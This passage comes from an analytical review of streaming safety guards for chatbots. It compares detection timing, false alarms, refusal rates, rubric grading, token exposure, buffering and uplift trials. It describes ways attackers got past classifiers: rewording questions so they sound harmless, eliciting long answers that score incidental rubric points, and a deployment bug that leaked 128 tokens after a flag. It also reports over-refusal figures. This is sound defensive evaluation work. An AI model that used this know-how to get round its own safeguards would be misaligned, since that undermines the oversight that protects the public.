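On average, SentGuard detects harmful answers earlier and raises fewer false alarms than the others. But one of the five test sets, StreamSafe, comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data. Without that set, SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream in early detection shrinks from 21 points to 13, and their false positive rates are nearly equal, at 8.1% and 8.5%. The clearest result is on WildGuardTest, where SentGuard flagged 88.7% of harmful answers within two sentences and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8%, with false positive rates of 4.5% and 4.0%.

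The averages combine test sets with very different results. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard caught 96.4% of the harmful answers in their first sentence but also flagged 15.2% of the harmless ones. On XSTest and WildGuardTest, it flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless answers. A provider whose traffic resembled Safe-RLHF would need a higher threshold to avoid flagging so many harmless answers, and would then catch some harmful ones later.

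"Two sentences" is also a short stretch of text. A program splits the answers at punctuation marks, and the pieces average about ten tokens in the StreamSafe test. Two pieces therefore contain about 20 tokens, the length of one sentence in the bank answer. Unless the harm begins at once, a guard that decides this early must rely heavily on the request or on a forecast of how the answer will continue.

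The StreamSafe results also show that guards trained on finished answers are much less reliable on partial text. On complete answers, the ordinary Qwen3Guard and WildGuard both have F1 scores above 95. When they judge the same kind of answers sentence by sentence, each flags about 45% of the harmless ones at some point, partly because each answer is checked repeatedly. Another reason may be that these answers include reasoning, in which a model can discuss a harmful request at length before refusing it.

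*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a tradeoff between catching harm that starts partway through an answer and doing well on ordinary benchmarks. The table compares two versions of the guard from an earlier round of training, both using the same stopping rule. One, the corrective model, is the original guard trained further on the corrective data. The other averages the corrective model's parameters with the original's.

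| Version | Onset recall | Average F1 on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The corrective model gains about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 it loses. The developers released an average, which suits a provider that wants the best overall verdicts. They suggest that a provider that cares more about stopping early might prefer a model closer to the corrective version.

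The corrective model's gain on the onset test and its loss in F1 may both be smaller than they look. The onset test came from the same process as the corrective data, which probably inflates the model's result. The model also gives scores in a narrower range, so a stopping rule tuned for it might recover some of the lost F1. Better tuning would be unlikely to recover all of it, because the developers found that no single threshold separated harmful from harmless answers as well as before.

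### What the on-time test measures

Kavumba and colleagues report that their guard, StreamGuard, stops 92.6% of harmful answers on time, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The difference is about 22 of the 813 answers in the test.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

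StreamGuard's advantage comes entirely from missing fewer harmful answers. It was on time for 97.4% of the answers it caught, and Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 97.6% of those it caught. The result is evidence that StreamGuard finds more harm in this test, but not that forecasting lets it find the same harm sooner.

The test could hardly have shown such a difference, because all of its answers are unsafe and the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them. Under the rule of two flagged tokens in a row, a guard that flagged every token regardless of content would stop every answer at the second token. It would stop essentially 100% of them on time with no misses, which is a better score than either guard achieved.

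The F1 scores for this test, 97.5 for StreamGuard and 95.9 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, have the same weakness. The test contains no harmless answers, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the share of harmful answers caught.

Kavumba and colleagues tested how often the guards flag harmless answers on a separate set, XSTest-Response. Of its about 368 harmless answers, StreamGuard flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 4.6%, or about 17 each, so neither guard flags everything. But these answers respond to different requests from the harmful ones in the timing test, so the results don't show whether a guard would also stop a safe answer that began like one of the 813.

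The results for the smaller models are less favourable to StreamGuard. Its 3-billion-parameter version flagged harmful answers on time slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream (92.4% against 91.0%), but it also flagged more of the harmless answers (6.0% against 4.9%). It may have made the extra detections simply because it flags answers more readily.

Variations in StreamGuard's training show the same tradeoff more directly. When it was trained to predict the highest of the 16 risk scores for each prefix, it flagged 95.1% of harmful answers on time, along with 6.8% of harmless ones. When it was trained to predict the lowest score, it flagged 82.5% of harmful answers on time and 9.0% late, along with 4.1% of harmless ones. Both versions had the same design and data, so changing how readily a guard flags answers can by itself shift its on-time rate by several percentage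 points.

A more informative test would pair each harmful answer with a safe one that has the same opening, and count a stop before the marked sentence as early instead of on time. The existing data allow only part of this test. Early stops can be identified in about 73 of the 813 answers, where the marked sentence is not the first. With so few answers, an on-time rate of 90% has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap between the two guards. Researchers would need to collect many more answers that turn harmful late, and compare guards at the same false positive rate.

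### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic's published figures seem to show a fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38% and then to 0.05%. Each counts something different.

| Figure | System | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2025 prototype, for four kinds of weapons | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 1.74% | Improved 2025 method, same subjects | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 0.38% | Improved 2025 method, chemical weapons only | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
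| 0.073% | Earlier design, as measured in the 2026 paper | Production queries refused |
| 0.05% | 2026 system | Production queries refused |

Paid attackers spent over 3,000 hours trying to defeat the prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its developers put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The improved version had a longer description of harmless content, more varied training data and new thresholds. With the same restricted subjects as the prototype, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. It also let through fewer of the attackers' recorded attempts, although the attackers had designed those attempts for the prototype. Most of the prototype's refusals therefore seem to have been unnecessary for its level of protection.

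The 0.38% comes from the improved method with a narrower set of rules, covering only chemical weapons. With classifiers, the chatbot refused in about 19 more of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations than it did without them, so sampling error alone could put the true increase anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 0.55%. The result also partly reflects the developers' choice of thresholds, which they set to block as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within limits on other data, including an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on conversations with several turns.

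Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% their table gives for a system of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers. They compare it with the 0.38%, which suggests a fall of nearly 90%, but the 0.38% counts conversations and the 0.05% counts queries. A conversation can contain many queries, any of which might be refused, so the same classifier would normally have a higher rate per conversation.

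Two intermediate designs in that table refused fewer queries than the final 2026 system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for far less computation and better security. Attackers found serious weaknesses in the final system at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with about 0.009 for the other two.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system judges real conversations without affecting them. The deployment covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Some of the queries the system would have refused were presumably real attempts to get weapons information, so it would have stopped at most about 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in a million.

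The refusal rate also doesn't show how many answers the system would have cut off partway. The classifiers check each request before the answer begins, and the rate combines queries blocked at that point with answers stopped later. Users see part of an answer only when it is stopped later. If it is stopped at sentence 8, for example, they have already read seven sentences.

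## Measuring what the reader saw before the cutoff

If a guard stops the bank answer after sentence 8, the reader keeps all eight sentences, including the false claim and the password request. Many tests would still count the answer as blocked. Cunningham and colleagues counted any alarm as a successful defence when they tested their probe, and they note that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed. Someone has to grade the part that reached the reader to find out what harmful content it contained.

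### Cutting each answer at the alarm

An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a test. Anthropic's main automated evaluation judged complete outputs, so a classifier could do well in it even if every alarm came after the harmful part. The appendix test used 10,000 outputs from attacks on the chatbot, all of them variations on ten questions about chemical weapons, and had three steps:

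1. Run the attacks past both classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Together they blocked 96.70%.
2. Take the answers that only the output classifier blocked, and cut each one at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold.
3. Have a language model compare each fragment with the answer of a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, and decide whether the fragment was harmful.

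The grader found 117 harmful fragments, which is 1.17% of the 10,000 attempts. Those attempts include attacks that the input classifier blocked before the chatbot wrote anything. The percentage is therefore suitable for judging the whole system, but it is little help in judging how well the output classifier times its stops. That requires dividing by the number of fragments, which the paper doesn't give. There can't have been more than 9,670, so at least 1.2% of the fragments were harmful. If the input classifier caught most of the attacks and left only 1,000 for the output classifier, the figure would be 11.7%.

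The 117 late stops also look larger next to the 330 attempts that neither classifier blocked. Adding them raises the number of possible successes by about a third, from 330 to 447. The true percentage increase may be greater, since some of the 330 probably produced refusals or useless answers.

The grader compared each fragment with a complete answer, but the appendix doesn't say how much of that answer a fragment had to contain to count as harmful. A fragment with a few useful details could easily have passed as harmless, so the 1.17% figure is closer to the share of attempts in which the fragment could serve as an answer than to the share in which it revealed anything useful.

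### Scoring an answer against a list

For most of its other results, Anthropic used rubric grading, which makes the comparison with an unprotected model more explicit. A rubric is a list of the key information that a good answer to one particular question contains. Language models write the list and apply it:

1. The helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model extracts the key phrases from each answer and groups them by topic, usually into 8 to 18 topics. Its instructions tell it to leave out general knowledge, safety advice and words that already appear in the question.
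3. The model merges the five lists, keeping the topics that most of the answers share.
4. A grader gives the answer under test one point for each topic it covers, however often the topic comes up. If the answer is in code or another language, a model first turns it into plain English.

The resulting rubric score means little by itself, because even the helpful-only answers typically cover only about two-thirds of the merged list. Anthropic therefore compares it with the average score of those answers, $\alpha$. In the bounty programme, which paid people to attack the prototype, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least

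$$\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The paper doesn't derive the factor of one half, but its threat model partly supports it. A non-expert needs detailed, correct and specific help with nearly every step of a weapons project, so a vague sketch shouldn't count as success. Requiring the full average would set the threshold too high, because an answer slightly worse than the unprotected model's would then count as safe. Half is a reasonable compromise, but a third or two-thirds would be as easy to defend.

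The choice affected the results considerably. At half the average, nine of the attackers' reports answered more than six of the ten target questions. When an answer had to match the unprotected model's level of detail, no report answered more than five.

Anthropic's automated tests use a lower threshold, a quarter of the average with a minimum of two points. For an answer to succeed, another language model must also classify it as addressing the question. In their own bounty programmes, Cunningham and colleagues kept the threshold at half. For their later systems, they also paid extra for a "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail.

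### Whether three points should count as zero

Suppose a rubric has 12 topics, unprotected answers score 8 on average, and a guard stops an answer after it has covered three topics.

| Line | Points needed | Does the fragment count as a success for the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the average (automated tests) | 2 | yes, if the final check agrees |
| Half (bounty programmes) | 4 | no |
| Three-quarters ("strong pass") | 6 | no |
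| Full average | 8 | no |

Under the bounty rule, this fragment counts the same as a refusal. That makes sense if the three topics are useless without the remaining ones, but not if the reader already knew the rest, and a rubric can't distinguish these cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic gives partial information some value. Its simplified model of a weapons project assigns a reader with less than half the detail a 5% chance of completing a step.

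A pass mark judges whether one answer could replace an unprotected one. A running total instead measures how much a person has collected. If $S_i$ is the set of topics in the $i$-th fragment that someone receives about a question, the total after $n$ fragments is

$$R_n = |S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_n|.$$

The union counts each topic only once. If two fragments each cover three topics and share one, the reader has seen five topics in total. That exceeds the threshold of four, but scoring each fragment separately would count both as successful blocks. Asking the same question again would probably add little, because the new answer is likely to open with the same topics. Fragments from different parts of a subject would overlap less.

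The two methods can also rank guards differently. Suppose guard A and guard B each stop 1,000 answers. Guard A leaves three points in each of 100 answers, guard B leaves four points in each of ten, and neither leaves any in the rest. By the pass mark, guard A has no failures and guard B has ten. By total points, guard A leaked 300 and guard B leaked 40. Guard A is better if only a fairly complete answer does damage, and guard B is better if every point does some damage.

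A running total never falls, so a chemistry student who uses a chatbot for a year might collect several points on a weapons rubric without ever asking about weapons. The provider would also have to link conversations and keep records of them. For a published test, the simplest solution is to report how many fragments received each score, so others can apply whichever threshold or total they prefer.

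### What the rubrics get wrong

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports two ways attackers gathered points without getting much help. Some elicited answers so long that they touched on many topics. Others reworded the question until it sounded harmless and received general information that shared vocabulary with the dangerous answer. The rubrics did not reliably separate this general knowledge from details someone could act on.

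The paper prints two submissions of the second kind, which scored 5 and 8 on a rubric of 12 topics. A helpful-only answer to the original question scored 10. A score of 8 matches the two-thirds that unprotected answers typically reach, yet Anthropic's reviewers judged both submissions less useful for causing harm than the helpful-only answer. The paper concludes that the most successful attackers had mainly beaten the grading rather than the classifiers. Anthropic was judging attacks on its own system, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But the conclusion is plausible, because the grader was told to count key phrases even when the answer as a whole made little sense.

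The final check in the automated tests should catch some of these cases. Anthropic found that making it a separate step reduced the number of harmless outputs marked as harmful. The bounty programme didn't include this step.

Rubrics can also understate harm. Every topic is worth one point, whether it is a routine step or the one detail that the reader couldn't have guessed. An answer that describes an unusual but workable method may score close to zero, since the rubric includes only topics that most of the five sample answers shared. If the helpful-only model makes the same mistake in most of its answers, an answer earns a point for repeating it.

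These faults affect stopped answers differently from complete ones. A long, rambling answer is more likely than a 60-token fragment to score incidental points. Part of the gap between their scores therefore comes from length, and comparing them may overstate how much useful information the guard withheld.

### Counting exposure in tokens

Grading fragments is slow and uncertain, so a simpler measure is also useful. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) defines exposure for video as the number of harmful frames the viewer has already seen. Exposure is zero if the guard acts at or before the first harmful frame, and includes every harmful frame if the guard never acts. The paper pairs this measure with the probability of interrupting a harmless video.

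The same calculation works for text. Let $H$ be the number of tokens from the onset to the end of the answer, and $d$ the number of those tokens that the model has written when the alarm comes. If the alarm comes before the onset, $d$ is negative. Let $\ell$ be the number of tokens that the system still sends after the alarm, and $B$ the number that it normally holds back. If every token after the onset counts as harmful, the exposure is

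$$E = \min\{H,\ \max(0,\ d + \ell - B)\},$$

and it is $H$ if the guard never raises an alarm.

In the bank answer, the false claim starts at token 121, so $H = 80$. An alarm at the end of sentence 7 gives $d = 20$. If the system stops at once and holds nothing back, the reader sees 20 harmful tokens.

Guards with similar detection rates can differ greatly in how much harmful text they let readers see. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a streaming check called ToRA. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, ToRA caught 83.6% of the 813 harmful answers in the Qwen Team's test, with a median delay of 5 tokens. A pilot version, trained without onset labels from a "teacher" model, caught slightly more (85.0%), but its median delay was 25 tokens, so readers would typically have seen about five times as much harmful text. The pilot was trained only once, so the size of the gap could be partly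 chance.

The value of $\ell$ depends on the rest of the system. Kavumba and colleagues divide the time a guard takes per token by the time the chatbot takes to write one. If this ratio is 1 or less, the guard keeps up. If it is between 1 and 2, about one more token reaches the reader before the stop, and higher ratios let through proportionally more. This seems to assume that a slow guard can catch up by reading several tokens at once. If it can't, it falls further behind throughout the answer.

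*HaloGuard 2.0* takes 23.7 milliseconds per step when it checks 64 answers at the same time, so it can keep up with a chatbot that writes 40 tokens a second, or one every 25 milliseconds. At 80 tokens a second, each step takes 1.9 times as long as the chatbot takes to write a token, and a guard that read one token per step would be 47 tokens behind by the time the chatbot had written 100. The developers also report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but this figure averages the computing time over the 64 answers, and each answer still waits the full 23.7 milliseconds for its verdict.

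Software errors can make $\ell$ much larger. During Anthropic's bounty programme for the prototype, one report seemed to show an attack that worked on every question. The cause was a deployment fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. With $\ell = 128$, the reader would have received the whole bank answer even if the classifier had flagged it at the start of sentence 5, 40 tokens before the onset.

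The truncation test can't detect a fault like this because it cuts the text exactly at the alarm, and the real system may not. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that infrastructure bugs can act as effective attacks, and that providers need to test the system from end to end. An end-to-end test of exposure would run harmful answers through the deployed product, including all its network and display software, and grade the text that arrives at the user's end.

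### Holding text back

A provider can reduce exposure by displaying text slightly after the model writes it. With the one-sentence buffer in Yu and colleagues' SentGuard, the reader never sees sentence 7 of the bank answer if the guard flags the false claim in it. If the guard misses that claim but flags the password request in sentence 8, the reader sees only up to sentence 7. Under the invented figures used earlier, a fraudster would then have 40% of a usable message instead of 85%.

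If a provider uses this kind of buffer to hold back $k$ sentences, the reader sees none of an answer that the guard flags within its first $k$ sentences. The timing score for detection within $k$ sentences is therefore the share of harmful answers that the buffer withholds completely. The table uses Yu and colleagues' results on WildGuardTest. The delays assume 40 tokens a second and ten tokens per sentence, which is the average length of the pieces in their own dataset. They exclude the guard's computing time.

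| Sentences held back | Delay before text appears | Withheld completely: SentGuard | Withheld completely: Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 s | 83% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 89% | 53% |
| 4 | 1 s | 93% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.5 s | 94% | 67% |

A longer buffer helps the slower guard more, but even with a six-sentence buffer it does worse than SentGuard with a one-sentence buffer. The figures somewhat understate how well both guards perform, because an answer cut off after a harmless opening doesn't count as withheld.

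A buffer can also have a fixed length in tokens. Suppose a guard watches many copies of the bank answer. In half of them it raises the alarm after 5 harmful tokens, in 30% after 20, in 15% after 50, and in the remaining 5% never. If the system stops at once, the exposure formula gives these results:

| Tokens held back | Delay | Average exposure | Answers with any exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 tokens | 100% |
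| 10 | 0.25 s | 13 tokens | 50% |
| 20 | 0.5 s | 8.5 tokens | 20% |
| 40 | 1 s | 5.5 tokens | 20% |
| 60 | 1.5 s | 4 tokens | 5% |
| 200 (whole answer) | 5 s | 4 tokens | 5% |

The first half-second of buffering cuts exposure by more than half, but the next half-second removes only 3 more tokens. Buffering more than 50 tokens doesn't reduce exposure further, because what remains comes from answers that the guard never flags. Every reader waits, including those with harmless questions, but only at the start. Once the model has finished and the guard has approved the last token, the provider can release the remaining buffered tokens immediately.

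Providers can also use a buffer to reduce false alarms. With Qwen3Guard-Stream, lowering the allowed false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the median delay in the *Run One, Get Two* test from 7 tokens to 17. Holding back ten more tokens, a quarter of a second at 40 tokens a second, would offset that increase. For ToRA, the delay rose only from 5 tokens to 8.3. However, the stricter setting can't catch more answers than the looser one, and a buffer doesn't help with answers the detector misses. A buffer as long as the median delay would also cover only about half of the cases, leaving some harmful text on the screen in many of the others.

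Some material, such as answers that include the model's reasoning, would need a much longer buffer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that in about 67% of these answers, its streaming guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens. Holding back 128 tokens would keep the answers caught in time entirely off the screen, but every reader would wait 3.2 seconds, and the other third of the harmful answers could still be partly visible.

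*HaloGuard 2.0* recommends a short buffer for providers that can't tolerate any leak under their most severe policies, but doesn't say how long it should be. Restricting the buffer to those policies is hard because the guard's score doesn't identify the policy at stake, so the provider would have to decide from the request whether to hold text back. The developers describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making a dangerous compound. A buffer chosen from the request would probably be switched off for that answer, whereas a half-second buffer on every answer would already be in place.

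## How much a fragment adds to what a reader can do

Two readers can gain different amounts from the same incomplete answer, but its token count and rubric score are the same for both. To measure the difference, researchers have to compare what each reader knows or can do with and without the fragment.

### The change in a reader's beliefs

Glukhov and colleagues measure how much a fragment adds to a reader's knowledge as $p_t \log (p_t/p_0)$, where $p_0$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities the reader assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after reading the fragment. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

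Suppose the question has four possible answers, A to D, and A is correct. A novice finds all four equally likely, so $p_0 = 1/4$. The chatbot's answer stops early, but the fragment rules out B. The novice's belief in A rises to 1/3, and the score is $\tfrac13 \log_2 \tfrac43 = 0.14$ bits. Other readers of the same fragment get other scores:

| What the reader already knew | Belief in A, before → after | Score |
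|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 → 1/3 | 0.14 bits |
| D is wrong | 1/3 → 1/2 | 0.29 bits |
| C and D are wrong | 1/2 → 1 | 1 bit |
| B is wrong | 1/3 → 1/3 | 0 |
| A is right | 1 → 1 | 0 |

The fragment is worth seven times as much to the reader who had already ruled out two options as to the novice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests another reason people with some training may gain more from a chatbot than novices: they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

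When a question has several forbidden answers, Glukhov and colleagues add up the scores for all of them and leave out beliefs in permissible answers. By the usual measure, mutual information, a reader who becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer has learned something, but a provider has no reason to prevent that.

The measure works best for questions whose forbidden answers someone can list. It also covers only what a reader believes, and a reader who knows the right answer may still be unable to carry it out.

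### How fragments add up

Suppose two later answers give the novice fragments that rule out C and D. Measured from the original belief of 1/4, the total is 0.14 bits after the first fragment, 0.5 after the second and 2 after the third. If a provider scored each fragment separately for a reader who knew nothing, each would get 0.14 bits, for a total of 0.42, about a fifth of the 2 bits they provide together. A rule that allowed up to 0.2 bits per answer would then let all three through.

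Updating the starting belief after each fragment brings the sum closer, but the three scores (0.14, 0.29 and 1) still add up to 1.43 bits instead of 2. The formula multiplies each gain by the belief the reader has reached at that point, so it discounts early progress that later matters.

The scores add up exactly if one averages over the outputs that the chatbot might return, as Glukhov and colleagues do in the version of the measure they use for guarantees. If $a$ is the forbidden answer and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs, their chain rule is

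$$I(a;\, y_1, y_2) = I(a;\, y_1) + I(a;\, y_2 \mid y_1).$$

The last term is the information a reader gains from the second output after reading the first. In the example, the novice doesn't know in advance whether a fragment will rule an option out or confirm it. Averaged over these possibilities, the three fragments provide 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 bits, for a total of 0.50 bits.

Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit on how much several outputs can reveal together. If no single output reveals more than $\epsilon$ on average, then $k$ outputs should reveal at most $k\epsilon$, plus a correction for outputs that are related in ways the true answer doesn't explain. This limit seems to be wrong for their measure, though it holds for ordinary mutual information. In the example, each fragment alone reveals 0.104 bits to the novice, and the correction is zero because the true answer fully determines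 what each fragment reports. Three fragments should therefore reveal at most 0.31 bits, but they reveal 0.50. The last step of the proof appears to sum over all possible answers, although the measure counts only forbidden ones.

A provider could fix the limit by applying $\epsilon$ to readers who already have the other fragments. The remaining fragment reveals 0.50 bits on average to someone who has ruled out C and D, so the provider could release it only if $\epsilon$ were at least that high. How much an answer can safely reveal therefore depends on the reader closest to the solution, and a provider usually can't tell who that is.

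Such limits make a chatbot less useful. One defence that Glukhov and colleagues analyse returns an empty answer at random, often enough to keep the average amount of information revealed below $\epsilon$. If the worst output would reveal 2 bits and the limit is 0.1, the chatbot can give a real answer only 5% of the time, so harmless users also lose 95% of the benefit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses a related measure and finds that the number of answers an attacker needs is inversely proportional to how much each one reveals.

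### From one question to a whole project

A weapons project raises many questions, and getting one of them right isn't enough. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* models a project as $N$ steps that must all succeed. A person with an unprotected model gets a detailed answer at every step and completes each step with a probability of 95%. Someone facing the classifiers has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one with half the detail, which lowers the chance of completing the step to 50%. The chance of finishing is then

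$$(0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50)^N = 0.77^N.$$

For a ten-step project, the average chance of success is 7% with the protected model, compared with 60% with the unprotected one. For 50 steps, it is about 2 in a million, compared with 7.7%, a 36,000-fold reduction. The paper, which simulates individual projects, reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The 60% and 40% come from the best of more than a hundred paid attackers, who could revise their attempts after learning which answers had enough detail, so Anthropic considers these figures pessimistic. The 50% for a partial answer is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Let $v$ be the value of a partial answer as a share of a full one. If a full answer always works, the chance of completing ten steps is $(0.6 + 0.4v)^{10}$. The last column instead uses the paper's assumption that a full answer works 95% of the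 time.

| Value of a partial answer | Ten steps, full answer always works | Ten steps, full answer works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |

Raising $v$ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes success nine times as likely, even though the attacker gets past the classifiers just as often. A guard that stops answers later leaves more detail in each fragment, which raises $v$.

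A rubric score can't supply this value, because half the topics on a list need not give half the chance of success.

### Steps that depend on each other

The model also treats each step as a separate draw. Suppose instead that an attacker's method either works on the whole subject or doesn't, so that 60% of attackers get detailed answers at every step and 40% get partial answers at every step. The rates per step are the same as before, but the chance of completing ten steps is now

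$$0.6 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.50^{10} = 36\%,$$

five times the original 7%. This is why Anthropic worries most about methods that work on nearly every question in a field.

Second attempts matter even more. If people can try each step twice, with independent chances of success, the probability of completing a step rises from 77% to 94.7%, and the probability of completing all ten steps rises to 58%. With an unprotected model and two attempts per step, the probability of completing all ten would be 98%. The classifiers therefore reduce the chance of success by less than half when people get two attempts per step, compared with a factor of eight when they get one.

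Two attempts are rarely independent, though. Someone who misunderstood a fragment the first time may misunderstand it again, and a beginner may not notice that a step has failed until several steps later. The appendix acknowledges most of these problems, noting that real steps depend on each other and differ in difficulty, and that people can recover from some mistakes by asking again.

### Trials in a laboratory

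Human trials replace such assumptions with measurements, at least for people who receive complete answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly divided into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

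| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result shows no benefit, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

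The chatbot group also got further, although it did not finish more often. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A test that counts only completed projects would not detect this kind of help, which may be the kind that fragments provide.

The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, and a fragment can add little to a step that most people complete without it. *Constitutional Classifiers* models a person with little detail as having a 5% chance of success, which would be far too low for a step like that.

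The trial also provides evidence about how steps depend on each other. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the chatbot group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with choosing materials on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several sets, and in their last attempt 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

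The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, although only 16% of the whole group completed the task. A many-step model that used the 16% and also included a separate chance of choosing the wrong materials would count those failures twice. Each step in the model needs the success rate of people who got the earlier steps right.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to wrong advice from the chatbots. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so a new trial could show a larger benefit.

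### Trials on computers and on paper

Chatbots helped much more with tasks that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with chatbots. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models' ordinary safeguards were on, and 89.6% of the participants who used the models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

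The one test set without a gain is the most relevant to fragments. On a long virology problem, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 0.58 and the chatbot group 0.53, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots would mainly have helped by finding the information in that paper, which the participants already had. This result fits the belief measure, which shows no gain when a fragment rules out an option the reader has already ruled out. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and the models sometimes refused to help.

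Zhang and colleagues also asked participants for their best guess and their confidence at regular intervals. The belief measure could use these numbers in place of a language model's, but participants were overconfident. When those with chatbots reported 100% confidence, they scored about 45% on average. Researchers would have to correct the stated confidence before putting it into the formula, or the result would greatly overstate what participants had learned.

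In other trials, people write plans and experts grade them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 527 participants with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a pre-release model, a second used only public tools, and a third used public tools and then revised its plans with the model on another day. This let the researchers measure the model's help in making a plan separately from its help in improving one. They counted a benefit as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the grading scale.

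Only the radiological plans met this standard, although the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. A good answer can thus add little if public sources already provide enough or if the reader can't use it. This is another reason not to treat a rubric score as a measure of uplift.

In at least one domain, the model had significant effects on both new and existing plans, but in opposite directions. A fragment might likewise help someone who is stuck and mislead someone who is starting out. However, no group revised its existing plans without the model, so some of any improvement in those plans could come from having a second day.

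The choice of comparison also affects what counts as uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Experts graded the plans on 14 points. This design measures how much more the new model helps than one people can already use. If the two models helped equally, both might still give novices a large advantage over the internet alone.

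### What full access implies for fragments

No published trial seems to have given people answers that a guard had cut off. Trials of full access to a model can still set a rough upper limit on how much a fragment helps, because someone with a complete answer can ignore everything after the cutoff. If a model's complete answers barely help a particular group with a task, fragments of those answers should barely help them either.

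The limit has exceptions. A complete answer may contain an error after the point where a guard would have stopped it, and a novice who reads on may act on it. The cutoff can also remove a correction or a warning that a step is likely to fail.

The laboratory trial also sets only a loose limit, since chatbots could still make success on a typical task up to 2.6 times as likely. The limit applies to novices using models from mid-2025 and doesn't cover trained readers, who may need only one detail, or models from late 2026.

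When full access helps a lot, as in the computer-based trial, the result is weak evidence of how much a fragment would help. A fragment could provide nearly all of the gain or none of it, depending on where the useful part comes in the answer. For a multiple-choice question, that part may be a single line, so a guard would remove most of the benefit if it stopped the answer just before that line and almost none if it stopped just after.

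Hong and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more were no more likely to complete the cell culture task. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from the additional text, so the finding doesn't show that shorter answers would have helped just as much.

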